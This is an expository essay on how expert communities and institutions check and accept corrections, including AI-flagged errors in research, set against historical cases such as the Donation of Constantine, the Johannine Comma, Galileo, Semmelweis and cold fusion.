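# How expert and authoritative communities absorb corrections produced by AI

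## What a correction is and when a community has accepted it

AI systems now report errors in published research and challenge the judgments of experts, and the communities that rely on them have to decide how to respond. An imagined example from *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) is small but has most of the features of larger cases. An AI tells a mathematician that Lemma 3.2 of a published paper, a minor result on which the main proof relies, fails for n = 2, and it shows why. The mathematician can confirm the failure in a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in the paper could take weeks.

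After those few minutes, one person has settled the matter, but the journal's website still shows the lemma as true, and later papers may build on it.

A correction is a claim, backed by reasons or evidence, that something a community accepts is wrong. A correction can itself be mistaken, so communities need a way to tell which ones are right. It can also target the support for a claim rather than the claim itself. For example, Zheng (2026), in *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to help examine a published proof that depends on a long computer calculation, and found 11 defects that affect the proof. The theorem may well be true, but the published calculation does not prove it.

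Absorption is the process by which a community reports a correction, checks it, accepts it, and then acts on it or enters it in the record. A correction can stall at any stage.

### Where corrections stall

Many corrections are never reported publicly. Castillo-Ramirez writes that journals rarely publish corrections and that experts know of many mistakes nobody has written down. Months before ChatGPT flagged an error in a proof in one of his papers, his co-author had pointed out the same error to him.

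A reported correction may turn out to be wrong. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes an early criticism that was plausible enough to support a counterexample. The software that extracted the text from a PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failure into the probability of success. The criticism was right about the altered formula, but that formula wasn't the one in the manuscript, so the auditors withdrew the criticism. In astrophysics, a widely shared post announced 872 "major errors" that Claude Opus 5.5 had flagged in published papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, looked at a few of them and found mistakes by the AI. One "error" was a paper's statement that its simulations matched observations, which Torrey thought was perhaps generous but backed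 by evidence. Torrey picked papers he already knew, so his checks can't be used to estimate how many of the other flags were wrong.

More often the check takes years. Shivantha, Au and colleagues (2025), in *Publishers' Response to Post‐Publication Concerns About Clinical Research in Women's Health*, wrote to editors and publishers about 891 papers whose data looked untrustworthy. By April 2024 only 263 had received a decision. The estimated median wait, allowing for the papers still pending, was 38 months, and 13% of cases reached a decision within a year. Of the 263 decisions, 227 were retractions or formal expressions of concern, so editors upheld most of the complaints they decided. That share could be inflated if editors dealt with the clearest cases first, but Shivantha and colleagues doubt they did, because some simple cases are still pending.

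Even leading experts can be slow to accept a well-founded correction. In October 1998 the mathematician Carlos Simpson posted an argument that a theorem published by Vladimir Voevodsky and Michael Kapranov about a decade earlier could not be true. Voevodsky (2014), in *Univalent Foundations*, recalls that he and Kapranov had already considered a similar objection and convinced each other that it did not apply. He remained sure of the theorem until the autumn of 2013. Voevodsky gives two reasons for the delay. Simpson had not located the faulty step, so the mistake could equally have been in his counterexample. Mathematicians also trust one another largely by reputation, and although other researchers stopped using the theorem, nobody challenged Voevodsky and Kapranov about it. The field had in effect acted on the correction years before Voevodsky accepted it, so the stages do not always come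 in order. The list of Voevodsky's papers on the Institute for Advanced Study's *Publications* page now carries a warning that Simpson showed the theorem to be false.

Even an official correction may change little. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) randomly sampled 397 papers that journals had retracted at least two years earlier. Other works had cited 212 of them (53%) a year or more after the retraction. Some of those citations could be warnings, but most probably are not. *Do links to retracted papers predict future retractions?* (2026) reports an earlier count by Hsiao and Schneider, who found that only 5.4% of the passages citing a retracted biomedical paper after its retraction mention the retraction.

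### Knowing better and having the power to decide

Voevodsky's colleagues treated him as an epistemic authority when they deferred to his reputation. An epistemic authority is a source that is more reliable than you on a subject, so you have reason to believe what it says. An editor who retracts a paper exercises institutional authority, which is the recognised power of an office or body to settle a question for its members, whether or not it is the most reliable judge. *Bocheński on authority* (2013) summarises a closely related distinction by the philosopher Józef Maria Bocheński, in which a teacher's authority over students covers statements, while an employer's authority over employees covers orders.

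A physics laboratory is an epistemic authority. Outsiders believe its measurements because people there did the work, but the laboratory cannot require anyone to agree. A better measurement from elsewhere replaces the old one without anyone having to rule on it.

Courts work differently. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Brown v. Allen* (1953), Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a court reviewing another court's decisions will reverse some of them, but that this does not prove the higher court does better justice. He thought that if there were a "super-Supreme Court", it would overturn many of the Supreme Court's own reversals. Of himself and his fellow justices, he wrote, "we are infallible only because we are final." Jackson was acknowledging that the Court's power to end a dispute does not depend on its being right more often than the judges below it.

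An AI system could therefore become an authority on what is true without gaining the authority to change a decision. Suppose it becomes more reliable than any judge at spotting faulty statistical calculations in trial evidence. A judge would then have reason to believe its reports, but the verdict would still stand until a court changed it.

### Epistemic dependence

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that even experts mostly do not, and could not, base their beliefs about their own field on evidence they have seen themselves. Epistemic dependence means relying on others for beliefs whose grounds you do not have or could not assess.

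Hardwig's main example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data at the Stanford Linear Accelerator. Five groups in different places then searched the pictures and isolated 47 relevant events. Many of the 99 would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. All of them were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Hardwig adds that most footnotes citing other work are also appeals to authority, so experts are laymen much of the time even within their own field.

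The underlying formula is that B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe p. B's reasons are about A, chiefly that A has carried out the necessary inquiry, so the case for p is no stronger after B hears of A's evidence than it was before. Hardwig rejects the objection that good reason to trust A is itself evidence for p. If another expert, C, has evidence against p, he argues, only A's reasons weigh against C's, and B's add nothing. The chain of trust has to end with a person who holds the evidence.

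Hardwig concludes from this that a rational layman will usually defer to the expert, believing the expert without checking the reasons. Asking other experts about the first one only lengthens the chain of deference. Hardwig does allow a layman to refuse to defer when there are signs of bias or bad faith, and says the layman should suspend belief, if possible, when the best experts disagree. Hardwig doesn't settle who, if anyone, *knows* the result of the 99-author experiment. Either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or the community knows the result and no single member does.

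The argument seems convincing as a description of how science works. Its weakness is that B may have little reason to trust A. Voevodsky describes a second error, in a paper that several groups of mathematicians studied in seminars from 1993 onward and used in their own work. None of them noticed that a key lemma was false. Voevodsky found the mistake in 1999–2000, while giving lectures at which Pierre Deligne checked every step. Voevodsky concluded that people hardly ever check a trusted author's technical argument in detail if it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

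### Calibrated trust

An AI has no doctorate and no colleagues to vouch for it, so the natural way to judge it is by its record. Trust in a source is calibrated when it matches how often the source is right on similar questions. If a source has been right on 80 of 100 such questions, and nothing else distinguishes the next one, its answer deserves about 80% confidence. Someone can trust that answer too much, by treating it as certain, or too little, by treating it as a coin toss.

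The most important words in this definition are "of that kind", because a source can be more accurate on some kinds of question than on others. Suppose that 50 of the 100 questions were about arithmetic and the source got 48 right, while the other 50 were about experimental design and it got 32 right. The total is still 80, but the source deserves 96% confidence on arithmetic and 64% on design. A reader who applies 80% to everything will trust it too little on arithmetic and too much on design.

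Gracia's study put 59 questions to five language models about passages of EU law that the EU had officially corrected. When a model committed to one version, it gave the uncorrected one 45% of the time. The rate was 53% for corrections to a provision's scope (which cases it covers) and 32% for all others. These numbers are rough. The plausible range for the 45% runs from 31% to 60%, the models were not leading ones, another AI graded the answers, and Gracia co-founded the company that developed the measuring instrument. But when the four larger models were shown both versions with dates and a label marking the correction, they picked the right one at least 99% of the time.

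### Language models, formal proofs, precision and recall

A large language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. The text they learn from includes errors that the responsible institutions corrected long ago. In one public dataset of legal training text, Gracia found that 1,989 of 2,082 officially corrected passages of EU law still contained the original errors. One was a directive that gave a record-keeping period of one year instead of the corrected two. Gracia could not show that the models' wrong answers came from such datasets.

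A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. It can be far too long for anyone to read. Scientific American describes an AI system that turned a paper on packing spheres in 24 dimensions into around 120,000 lines of Lean. Writing a proof this way also exposes hidden assumptions. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) describes its author's attempt to formalise his own argument about magic squares. He got stuck at the last step, though Lean did not point out an error there. To continue, he had to state the step as a separate claim, and he then saw that his manuscript did not prove it.

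Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians translated theorems from 50 papers into Lean by hand, reviewed them, and then had AI models audit the files. The models found mistakes in the translation of 11. In 7 others, the paper itself had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, so the theorem was false as stated.

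Precision is the share of a checker's flagged errors that are real, and recall is the share of real errors that it flags. Because most published claims are true, a checker can judge most claims correctly and still have poor precision. Suppose an AI checks 1,000 lemmas, 20 of which are false, and judges true and false lemmas alike correctly 95% of the time. It flags 19 of the 20 false lemmas, so its recall is 95%, but it also flags 49 of the 980 true ones. Only 19 of its 68 flags are real errors, a precision of 28%. Calibrated trust in its corrections should therefore be 28%, even though it is right about 95% of all lemmas.

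Precision is easier to measure than recall, since an expert can check the flags one by one. Measuring recall requires a list of the real errors, which rarely exists. *KAPPA* (2026), a system that checks proofs in statistics papers, got around this by using three cases where the authors had already published a correction. It missed none of the published errors and raised no false alarms, though three cases are very few. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) points out that an AI that finds nothing wrong with a paper has only failed to refute it on the attempts it made.

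### Four views and what divides them

There are four views on how the mathematician should treat the AI's correction of the lemma that fails for n = 2. The first is that the mathematician should *check it*, and if the calculation holds, the lemma is false, whoever or whatever noticed. The second is that people should *understand it* before they accept it, so a verdict from Lean on a proof nobody can follow would not be enough. The third is that the mathematician should *defer to it* wherever the AI is the more reliable judge. In the strictest form of this view, called preemption, the AI's word replaces the mathematician's own reasons rather than being weighed alongside them. The fourth is that the mathematician should *leave it to the office that decides*, which might be the journal for a lemma and is a court or a religious authority in other fields.

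The four hardly differ in practice on a two-minute calculation. They disagree more on harder cases, and much of that disagreement depends on three questions of fact. The first is whether AI can find errors that the consensus denies, or mostly repeats what is already in its training text. The second is how often its corrections are right, and who could check them all if they arrive by the thousand. The third is whether experts now trust AI too little or too much, and whether they can keep the skill to check it once they rely on it.

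## Four historical corrections that met institutional resistance

Scholars and scientists were correcting powerful institutions long before AI systems were. In 1440 Lorenzo Valla showed that the Donation of Constantine, a document supporting the pope's political power, was a forgery. In 1516 Erasmus printed the New Testament without a famous verse about the Trinity because he could not find it in any Greek manuscript. A century later Galileo argued that the earth moves, and in 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, concluded that his colleagues were infecting the women whose babies they delivered. All four were right on the main point, and all met resistance. Since nobody seriously disputes the answers any more, historians can date the stages by which each correction was accepted and look for what delayed it.

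### The Donation of Constantine

The Donation of Constantine is an eighth-century forgery, probably written in the office that drew up the pope's documents. It purports to be a decree from the early fourth century in which the Roman emperor Constantine recounts how Pope Sylvester baptised him and cured his leprosy, and grants Sylvester and all later popes Rome, Italy and the western provinces. Almost everyone accepted it as genuine from the ninth century to the fifteenth. Christopher Coleman, who translated the work that exposed the forgery, *Discourse on the Forgery of the Alleged Donation of Constantine* (1922), counts at least ten popes who cited the document.

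Lorenzo Valla, an expert on classical Latin, compared the decree's wording with the way Romans of Constantine's time wrote. The decree has Constantine acting "together with all our satraps". Satraps were Persian governors, and in *The treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* he objects that he has never read of one in Rome or any Roman province. The decree also gives the pope a diadem of pure gold and gems. Valla replies that a diadem was a band of cloth, and that the forger was picturing the crown of a later king. His simplest argument is that the decree ranks Constantinople among the great bishoprics of the Church, yet towards the end Constantine announces that he intends to build the city.

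Anyone with good Latin and a decent library could check these points, and other people had found some of them independently. Coleman notes that Nicholas of Cusa, a German churchman, had made part of the same case about seven years earlier, in some respects better. In England, Bishop Reginald Pecock also rejected the Donation, mostly by comparing it with histories and chronicles. *Reginald Pecock and Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (2019) finds no reason to think that Pecock had read Valla, and points out that both men sometimes relied on texts as dubious as the Donation. Their conclusion survived because enough of their other arguments were sound.

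The papacy stood to lose a legal basis for its claims to rule territory. Valla also had an interest, as secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, who was fighting Pope Eugenius IV for the kingdom of Naples. Camporeale says in *Lorenzo Valla's Oratio on the Pseudo-Donation of Constantine* that Valla wrote in support of Alfonso's claim. Valla told a cardinal in 1443 that he had acted for truth, for religion and for a certain renown, and not from hatred of the pope. Readers who doubted his account of his motives could still check whether Rome had satraps.

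Historians disagree about how much the forgery still mattered by then. In *Humanism and Truth*, Fubini quotes a modern editor of the treatise who thinks the Donation was no longer a pressing political issue. Fubini counters that the duke of Milan used a similar argument in a diplomatic offer to Florence in 1443, the year the treatise first circulated. Coleman takes a middle position, that the popes' control rested mainly on the power they actually held and to a smaller but real extent on documents like this one. If so, the papacy could safely have given up the Donation sooner than it did.

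The treatise took about three years to circulate and more than seventy to reach print. Ulrich von Hutten, a German writer hostile to Rome, published it in 1517 according to Coleman, or in 1519 according to the article on Pecock and Valla. His edition, *De donatione Constantini quid ueri habeat*, has an introduction addressed to Pope Leo X. Print gave the correction a much larger audience, but it also led supporters of the Reformation to use the treatise against Rome. The Catholic scholar Augustinus Steuchus wrote a defence of the Donation in 1547, and Rome put Valla's treatise on its list of forbidden books in 1559. In 1592, 152 years after Valla wrote, Cardinal Cesare Baronius, the leading Catholic historian of the day, conceded in his history of the Church that the document was a forgery, though he suspected Greeks of having made it.

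Although the Church resisted Valla's argument, Pope Nicholas V gave him a post in the papal administration in 1448. Modern historians have gone further than Valla did, using "satraps" and other odd words to trace the forgery to the papal offices of the 750s and 760s.

### The Johannine Comma

In the King James Bible, the First Letter of John names three heavenly witnesses, the Father, the Word and the Holy Ghost, and adds that "these three are one." This passage is called the Johannine Comma, where "comma" means a short clause. John almost certainly did not write it. It appears in later Latin manuscripts of the letter but is missing from nearly all Greek ones, and the New Testament was written in Greek. The encyclopedia article *Johannine Comma* traces the first quotation of it as scripture to Priscillian, a fourth-century Spanish bishop, or one of his disciples.

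Desiderius Erasmus left the clause out of his 1516 and 1519 editions of the New Testament because none of the Greek manuscripts he had looked at in England, Brabant and Basel contained it. Checking this required Greek as well as Latin, and access to manuscripts scattered across the libraries of Europe. But a critic could refute him by producing one old Greek manuscript that contained the clause.

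According to McDonald's *Biblical criticism in early modern Europe* (2016), medieval western theologians considered the clause the clearest biblical evidence for the Trinity, the teaching that God is three persons in one. Edward Lee, an English theologian who later became archbishop of York, warned that leaving it out could revive Arianism, an ancient heresy that denied Christ was fully God. But the doctrine did not depend on the clause, since bishops had condemned Arianism at the Council of Nicaea in 325, decades before Priscillian quoted the clause. Some believers later saw the weak proof text as a liability. McDonald's *Raising the ghost of Arius* (2011) quotes the classicist Richard Porson, who wrote in 1790 that a weak argument for a good cause makes people suspicious of the cause.

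In 1522 Erasmus put the Comma Johanneum back into his New Testament. For more than a century and a half, scholars explained this by saying that he had rashly promised to include the clause if anyone could show him a single Greek manuscript that had it, and that someone then produced one for the purpose. De Jonge (1980), in *Erasmus and the Comma Johanneum*, found no such promise in Erasmus's works. The earliest mention of it he knew of dates from 1818. The story probably comes from a passage in which Erasmus explains to Lee why he had left the words out, saying that he *would have* included them if any of his manuscripts had contained them.

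The story is partly true. Erasmus did receive the clause in Greek between May 1520 and June 1521, copied from a manuscript now in Dublin, and de Jonge thinks it almost certain that someone produced that manuscript for the purpose. But Erasmus, who remained convinced that the clause did not belong, said he restored it to leave nobody a pretext for slandering him. He wanted as many people as possible to read his new Latin translation, and a reputation for heresy would have prevented that.

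Erasmus withdrew his correction without changing his mind. Later printers copied the 1522 reading, and it passed into the King James Bible of 1611. A reader who compared printed Greek editions a century after Erasmus would have found the clause in most of them, and might have mistaken this for independent support.

The Vatican did not rule on the clause until January 1897, when the Holy Office, its department for policing doctrine, decided that a Catholic could not safely deny or even doubt the clause's authenticity. In June 1927 the Holy Office declared that scholars were free to doubt or reject the clause after weighing the evidence, provided they accepted any future judgment of the Church. It explained the earlier ruling as a rebuke to private teachers who had claimed the right to settle the question themselves. On this account, the 1897 ruling defended the Holy Office's authority and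 did not depend on its judging Greek manuscripts better than scholars could. Either way, a Catholic scholar in 1900 could not publish the right answer. The Vatican's revised Latin Bible of 1979 omits the clause.

### Galileo and the motion of the earth

In the early 1600s nearly everyone believed that the sun circles a motionless earth. Copernicus had proposed the reverse in a book published in 1543. Its unsigned preface, by the Protestant theologian Andreas Osiander, described the idea as an aid to calculation. According to *At the Roots of the 1616 Decree*, the Church's first considered reply to Galileo drew the same distinction, allowing astronomers to calculate with a moving earth as long as they did not say that it really moved.

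Cardinal Robert Bellarmine, the most influential Catholic theologian in Rome, replied to Paolo Foscarini, a friar who had argued that scripture and Copernicus were compatible. In his *Letter to Paolo A. Foscarini, on Galileo’s Claim in favor of Heliocentrism* (1615), Bellarmine says that if someone truly demonstrated that the earth circles the sun, theologians would have to reexamine the passages that seem to say otherwise. They should say "that we do not understand them" rather than call a demonstrated truth false. He adds that he will not believe in such a demonstration until he sees one, and that showing the theory fits the observations would not be enough, because a false theory might fit them too.

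The rest of the letter makes this test much harder to pass than it looks, though many defenders of the Church have presented it as fair. Bellarmine writes that the Church Fathers and the modern commentators all read the passages literally, that the Council of Trent forbade interpretations against the Fathers' consensus, and that when in doubt, one must keep to the Fathers' reading. He also argues that Solomon, who wrote that the sun rises and returns to its place, had his wisdom from God and so was unlikely to contradict anything "capable of being demonstrated". That argument makes a proof improbable before anyone has looked for one. Bellarmine then considers the suggestion that Solomon was only describing appearances, as a ship's passenger sees the shore move away. He answers that the passenger knows the shore is still and corrects the mistake, but that nobody needs to correct the impression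 that the earth stands still, because we plainly experience that it does.

Galileo could not prove in 1616 that the earth moves. His telescope had shown that Venus goes through a full set of phases, like the moon, so Venus must circle the sun. This ruled out Ptolemy's ancient system, but not the system of the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe, which predicts the same phases because its planets circle the sun while the sun circles the earth. There was also evidence against a moving earth. If the earth moves, nearby stars should shift slightly against distant ones over the year, and nobody could detect any shift. Copernicans replied that the stars were too far away for the shift to be detected. But stars looked like small discs through a telescope, and a star that looked that size at such a distance would have to be vastly larger than the sun. Astronomers learned only later that the discs are an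 optical illusion. Galileo's favoured proof was that the earth's motion causes the tides by sloshing the seas about. This was wrong, and it implied one high tide a day, while most coasts have two.

By 1633 the case for the earth's motion was much stronger. Johannes Kepler had shown that the planets move in ellipses, and his tables of 1627 predicted their positions far more accurately than earlier ones. In 1631 the French astronomer Pierre Gassendi watched Mercury cross the face of the sun close to the time Kepler had given. Galileo did not use the ellipses in his *Dialogue* of 1632 and again relied on the tides. Direct evidence of the earth's motion came in 1728, when James Bradley discovered that the earth's speed causes a small yearly wobble in the apparent positions of stars. In 1838 Friedrich Bessel measured the long-sought shift of a nearby star.

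Perhaps a few dozen people in Europe had the instruments and mathematics to check Galileo's argument. Some of the best were Jesuit astronomers in Rome, who confirmed his observations in 1611. The Church's judges, however, were theologians, and they were worried about more than astronomy. Motta's *Nature, Faith, and the Judge of Faith* describes the complaint that a Dominican friar, Niccolò Lorini, sent to Rome in February 1615. It accused "Galileists" of holding that scripture should come last in questions about nature and that its interpreters often err. Half a century after the Council of Trent had answered the Protestants, the Church could hardly give mathematicians the right to interpret the Bible.

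If the Church had followed the more open half of Bellarmine's letter, it would have treated the question as unsettled. Instead, in February 1616 the Holy Office's advisers called the claim that the sun stands still absurd in philosophy and formally heretical. In March Rome banned Foscarini's book and suspended Copernicus's until someone corrected it. In 1633 the Inquisition found Galileo "vehemently suspected of heresy", made him renounce the earth's motion and confined him to his house for the rest of his life. A well-informed astronomer of the time, or a language model trained on the books of 1633, might have told the judges that the evidence of 1616 justified doubt about the earth's motion. But that evidence did not justify forbidding people to argue for it, because the missing demonstration could only come from such argument.

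Most astronomers had accepted a moving earth by the late seventeenth century. The Church withdrew its objection gradually. It allowed a censored edition of Galileo's *Dialogue* to be printed in 1744 and dropped the general ban on books teaching the earth's motion in 1758. As late as 1820, a papal censor refused permission for an astronomy textbook by Giuseppe Settele, a priest in Rome, because it presented the motion as fact. The Holy Office overruled him, and in 1822 it explicitly permitted such books. The next edition of the list of forbidden books, in 1835, omitted the works by Copernicus and Galileo. In 1992 Pope John Paul II acknowledged that the theologians who judged Galileo had been mistaken.

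### Childbed fever in Vienna

Childbed fever is an infection that killed many women soon after they gave birth. Physicians in the 1840s blamed it on many things, including the weather and bad air. Vienna's General Hospital had two maternity clinics. From about 1840, medical students and junior doctors trained in one and midwives in the other, and many more women died in the doctors' clinic. A woman's clinic depended mainly on the day she arrived, so the comparison was unusually fair for its time. It was still imperfect because, as Stang, Standl and Poole (2022) note in *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology*, women knew the doctors' clinic's reputation, and the healthier ones could more easily time their arrival to avoid it.

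Ignaz Semmelweis, a young assistant in the doctors' clinic, tried several explanations without success. Then in March 1847 his colleague Jakob Kolletschka died after a student cut him with a scalpel during an autopsy, and the damage in his body resembled that in the dead women. Doctors and students went from autopsies to the maternity ward. Midwives did no autopsies. Semmelweis concluded that hands carried matter from the corpses, and in mid-May 1847 he made everyone wash in a chlorine solution. Stang and colleagues recalculated the deaths in the doctors' clinic from his figures:

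| Period | What was happening | Deaths and admissions | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1840 – October 1846 | Frequent autopsies, no chlorine | 2,117 of 18,793 | 11.3% |
| November 1846 – March 1847 | Few autopsies, no chlorine | 75 of 1,523 | 4.9% |
| April 1847 | Semmelweis back, autopsies resume | 57 of 312 | 18.3% |
| June 1847 – February 1849 | Chlorine washing | 122 of 6,189 | 2.0% |

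The death rate in the midwives' clinic was around 3 to 4% before the washing began, according to *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis and His Times*. In 1848 the rate was 1.3% in both clinics. The doctors' clinic had improved by about ten percentage points, closing the gap as Semmelweis's explanation predicts. But the midwives' clinic had also improved by two or three points without any chlorine, so washing cannot account for every life saved in those years.

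In December 1847 the Viennese physician Ferdinand von Hebra announced in a medical journal Ignaz Semmelweis's discovery that handwashing could prevent puerperal fever, and asked other hospitals to report whether it worked for them. Any maternity hospital could have checked by having its staff wash their hands and recording the deaths. Some doctors were impressed, but most were not. *Prophylaxis of Epidemic of Puerperal Fever*, a journal notice of January 1852, calls the evidence "overwhelming".

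One reason for the resistance was a reasonable argument about cause and effect. *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected* (Kadar and Croft, 2020) translates an 1850 editorial from a Paris medical journal that accepted that deaths had fallen but not that washing was the cause. The editors wrote that the fall "could be due to a completely different circumstance", and that everyone knew epidemics of childbed fever came and went. Johann Klein, the head of Semmelweis's clinic, had the same objection. The second row of the table gives it some support, since deaths had more than halved *before* anyone washed in chlorine. Semmelweis answered that the assistant in charge during those months rarely did autopsies, and that deaths shot up when Semmelweis returned and resumed them. This is persuasive, but a reader in Paris would have had to take his word for who had done autopsies and when.

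Early publicity added to the resistance. Hebra compared the washing period with April and May 1847 alone, two of the worst months, and left out the good months just before. Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, blame the resistance largely on these first results, which covered only seven months, had an average death rate of 3.04%, and included an outbreak that began with a patient who had an infected cancer of the womb. Semmelweis had not yet realised that living patients could also be a source of infection, so staff washed when they entered the ward but not between patients. Lynøe and colleagues also say that the much better figures for 1848 remained unpublished until 1861, but Kadar and Croft show that Friedrich Wieger, a Strasbourg doctor who had visited the clinic, published them in April 1849. The Paris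 editors were responding to Wieger's article, so better figures were available but did not settle the matter.

Semmelweis also claimed more than his data could support. He came to define childbed fever as the result of absorbing decaying animal matter, so by definition nothing else could cause it. His successor as assistant, Carl Braun, listed 30 possible causes and put infection from corpses at number 28. *What happened at Vienna's Allgemeines Krankenhaus after Semmelweis's contract as Assistant* (Jadraque and Carter, 2017) argues that physicians of the time thought of a disease as a set of symptoms with many causes, so his definition seemed close to nonsense to them. Hospital politics added to the resistance, because younger professors were using his success against Klein and the older generation. When one of them, Josef Skoda, got the medical faculty to appoint a commission to examine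 the results, Klein protested and the ministry stopped it. Doctors who accepted Semmelweis's explanation would also have had to accept that they had been killing their patients.

Jadraque and Carter conclude from the records that Braun, who fought Semmelweis's theory throughout his career, probably kept the chlorine washing at the doctors' clinic in Vienna, contrary to the usual story that the washing stopped and deaths rose again. From April 1849 to the end of 1853, under Braun, the clinic had about 66 more deaths than it would have had at Semmelweis's average rate. A return to the rate of 1846 would have meant about 2,208 more. Lynøe and colleagues write that staff washed only half-heartedly after Semmelweis left, and that mortality reached 9.1% in 1854. Both accounts may be right, since that peak came just after the years Jadraque and Carter counted, and the practice could have lasted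 five years and then slipped. A hospital that follows a rule without believing the reason for it may not notice when its staff begin to care less about the rule.

Semmelweis died in an asylum in 1865. *Rediscovering Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818-1865)* dates his vindication to about fifteen years later, when medicine adopted germ theory and doctors had a reason to expect what he had found.

### The four cases compared

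| | Donation of Constantine | Johannine Comma | Motion of the earth | Childbed fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Error** | A forged decree taken as genuine | A late addition read as scripture | The sun circles a motionless earth | Doctors' hands play no part |
| **Evidence** | Words and facts from the wrong century | Absence from Greek manuscripts | Phases of Venus, later Kepler's tables | Deaths before and after washing |
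| **Who could check** | Anyone with good Latin | Scholars of Greek with access to manuscripts | A few dozen astronomers | Any maternity hospital |
| **What the institution stood to lose** | A legal claim to territory | A proof text, and control over scripture | Control over how to read scripture | The doctors' good name |
| **Reported** | 1440, in print by 1519 | 1516 | 1543, with telescopic evidence from 1610 | 1847 |
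| **Specialists mostly agreed** | 1500s | 1800s | Late 1600s | About 1880 |
| **Institution acted** | 1592 | 1927 | 1758 to 1835 | 1847 for washing, about 1880 for the theory |

The dates for agreement among specialists are approximate because there was no formal vote. How easy a correction was to check explains less about how long it took to be accepted than one might expect. The correction to the Comma took four centuries, although checking it required only patient comparison of manuscripts. The earth's motion was by far the hardest of the four to prove, yet the Church dropped its general ban on the idea 169 years before it let Catholic scholars reject the Comma.

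### Cold fusion, and why the remembered rebels were right

People usually conclude from these stories that institutions resist outsiders who are right. The stories don't justify treating resistance as a point in the outsider's favour, as some do, because when an outsider is wrong, people don't tell it as a story about outsiders.

On 23 March 1989 two chemists, Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar. Fusion, the process that powers the sun, normally needs temperatures of millions of degrees. Fleischmann and Pons had passed a current through heavy water with a palladium electrode and measured more heat than they thought any chemical reaction could produce. If they were right, physicists had misunderstood something fundamental, and the world had a cheap new source of energy.

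Like Semmelweis, Fleischmann and Pons had a simple experiment, a surprising measurement and no accepted theory to explain it. Fleischmann was also a far more eminent scientist than Semmelweis had been. Physicists were scornful from the start, and supporters of cold fusion pointed out that those working on conventional fusion had large research budgets to protect. Someone who had learned from Semmelweis's rejection in Vienna to distrust scornful experts would have had good reason to back the two chemists.

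The difference was that other laboratories mostly failed to reproduce the result. Hundreds could build the apparatus, and within weeks many had. A few reported success, but some of these soon withdrew or qualified their results. Researchers at Georgia Tech, for example, found that their neutron detector was reacting to heat. By 1 May a team at the California Institute of Technology had reported finding neither the extra heat nor any nuclear products, and had suggested errors in how the chemists had measured heat. In November a panel for the U.S. Department of Energy concluded that the evidence was not convincing. It advised against a special programme but supported modest funding for well-designed experiments.

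The missing nuclear products were the most serious problem. When two nuclei of heavy hydrogen fuse, they release about 6 × 10⁻¹³ joules on average, and roughly half the time they emit a neutron. One watt of heat would therefore take about 1.7 trillion fusions a second and release about 800 billion neutrons a second, enough to kill anyone who stood next to the jar for long. Fleischmann and Pons reported tens of thousands of neutrons a second, millions of times too few. Some defenders said this was an unknown kind of fusion that produced no neutrons. That made the claim harder to refute, but the claim then depended entirely on the heat measurement, which other laboratories could not reproduce reliably. A search funded by Google and published in 2019 also found no sign of cold fusion.

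Rejecting cold fusion took about eight months from the press conference to the government panel, and the physicists who scoffed in the first week turned out to be right. Remembering only the cases where the challengers were right is misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 people challenge an expert consensus and 10 of them are right. Suppose also that institutions are fairly bad at judging challenges, and resist 6 of the 10 good ones along with 81 of the 90 bad ones. Of the 87 challenges they resist, only 6, or about 7%, are correct. If a historian a century later writes only about those 6, everyone in the book who met resistance will have been right. But the challengers who actually met resistance were less likely to be right than challengers overall, at 7% compared with 10%. The same is true whenever experts resist bad challenges more often than good ones, which we should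 expect of experts.

People also forget the corrections that institutions accepted quickly. In 1956 the physicists Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang questioned the belief that the laws of nature treat left and right alike. Within months, Chien-Shiung Wu's experiment showed that the belief is false for some kinds of radioactive decay. Physicists accepted the result almost at once, and Lee and Yang won the Nobel Prize in 1957. The correction was at least as large as Semmelweis's, but it rarely appears in essays on how experts treat unwelcome news.

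The remembered cases also change as people retell them. Lerner, in *Searching for Semmelweis*, describes a Budapest museum display that credits the surgeon Joseph Lister with a tribute to Semmelweis that Lister never made. The legend of Erasmus's promise lasted for generations among excellent scholars. Histories also tend to leave out what the people who made the corrections got wrong. Galileo's favourite proof was a mistake, and so was one of Erasmus's favourite theories. Erasmus believed that the Greeks had altered many of their manuscripts to match the Latin Bible, so he dismissed the Codex Vaticanus, now one of the most valued copies of the New Testament. He had an excellent record, but this correction was false, and it misled an expert two centuries later. De Jonge traces the error into the work of Johann Jakob Wettstein, whose great edition of 1751–52 rejected most of the oldest manuscripts.

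### What seems to speed acceptance

Subject to those cautions, institutions seem to move faster when they can change their practice without conceding the reason for the change. Braun could keep using chlorine while denouncing Semmelweis. In 1620 Rome let Catholics read Copernicus again after a few edits that made the earth's motion sound like a hypothesis. A way to save face probably also helps. Baronius could admit the forgery more comfortably because he suspected Greeks of it, and in 1927 the Holy Office presented its change of position as a clarification.

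Corrections seem to meet more resistance when they come from an institution's enemy or soon become useful to one. Valla worked for a king at war with the pope, and one of the papacy's fiercest critics published his work. Semmelweis's allies were his chief's rivals. Those who denied the Trinity welcomed the removal of the Comma. None of this bears on whether the corrections were true, but it gave the institutions a reason to ask first who benefited from them.

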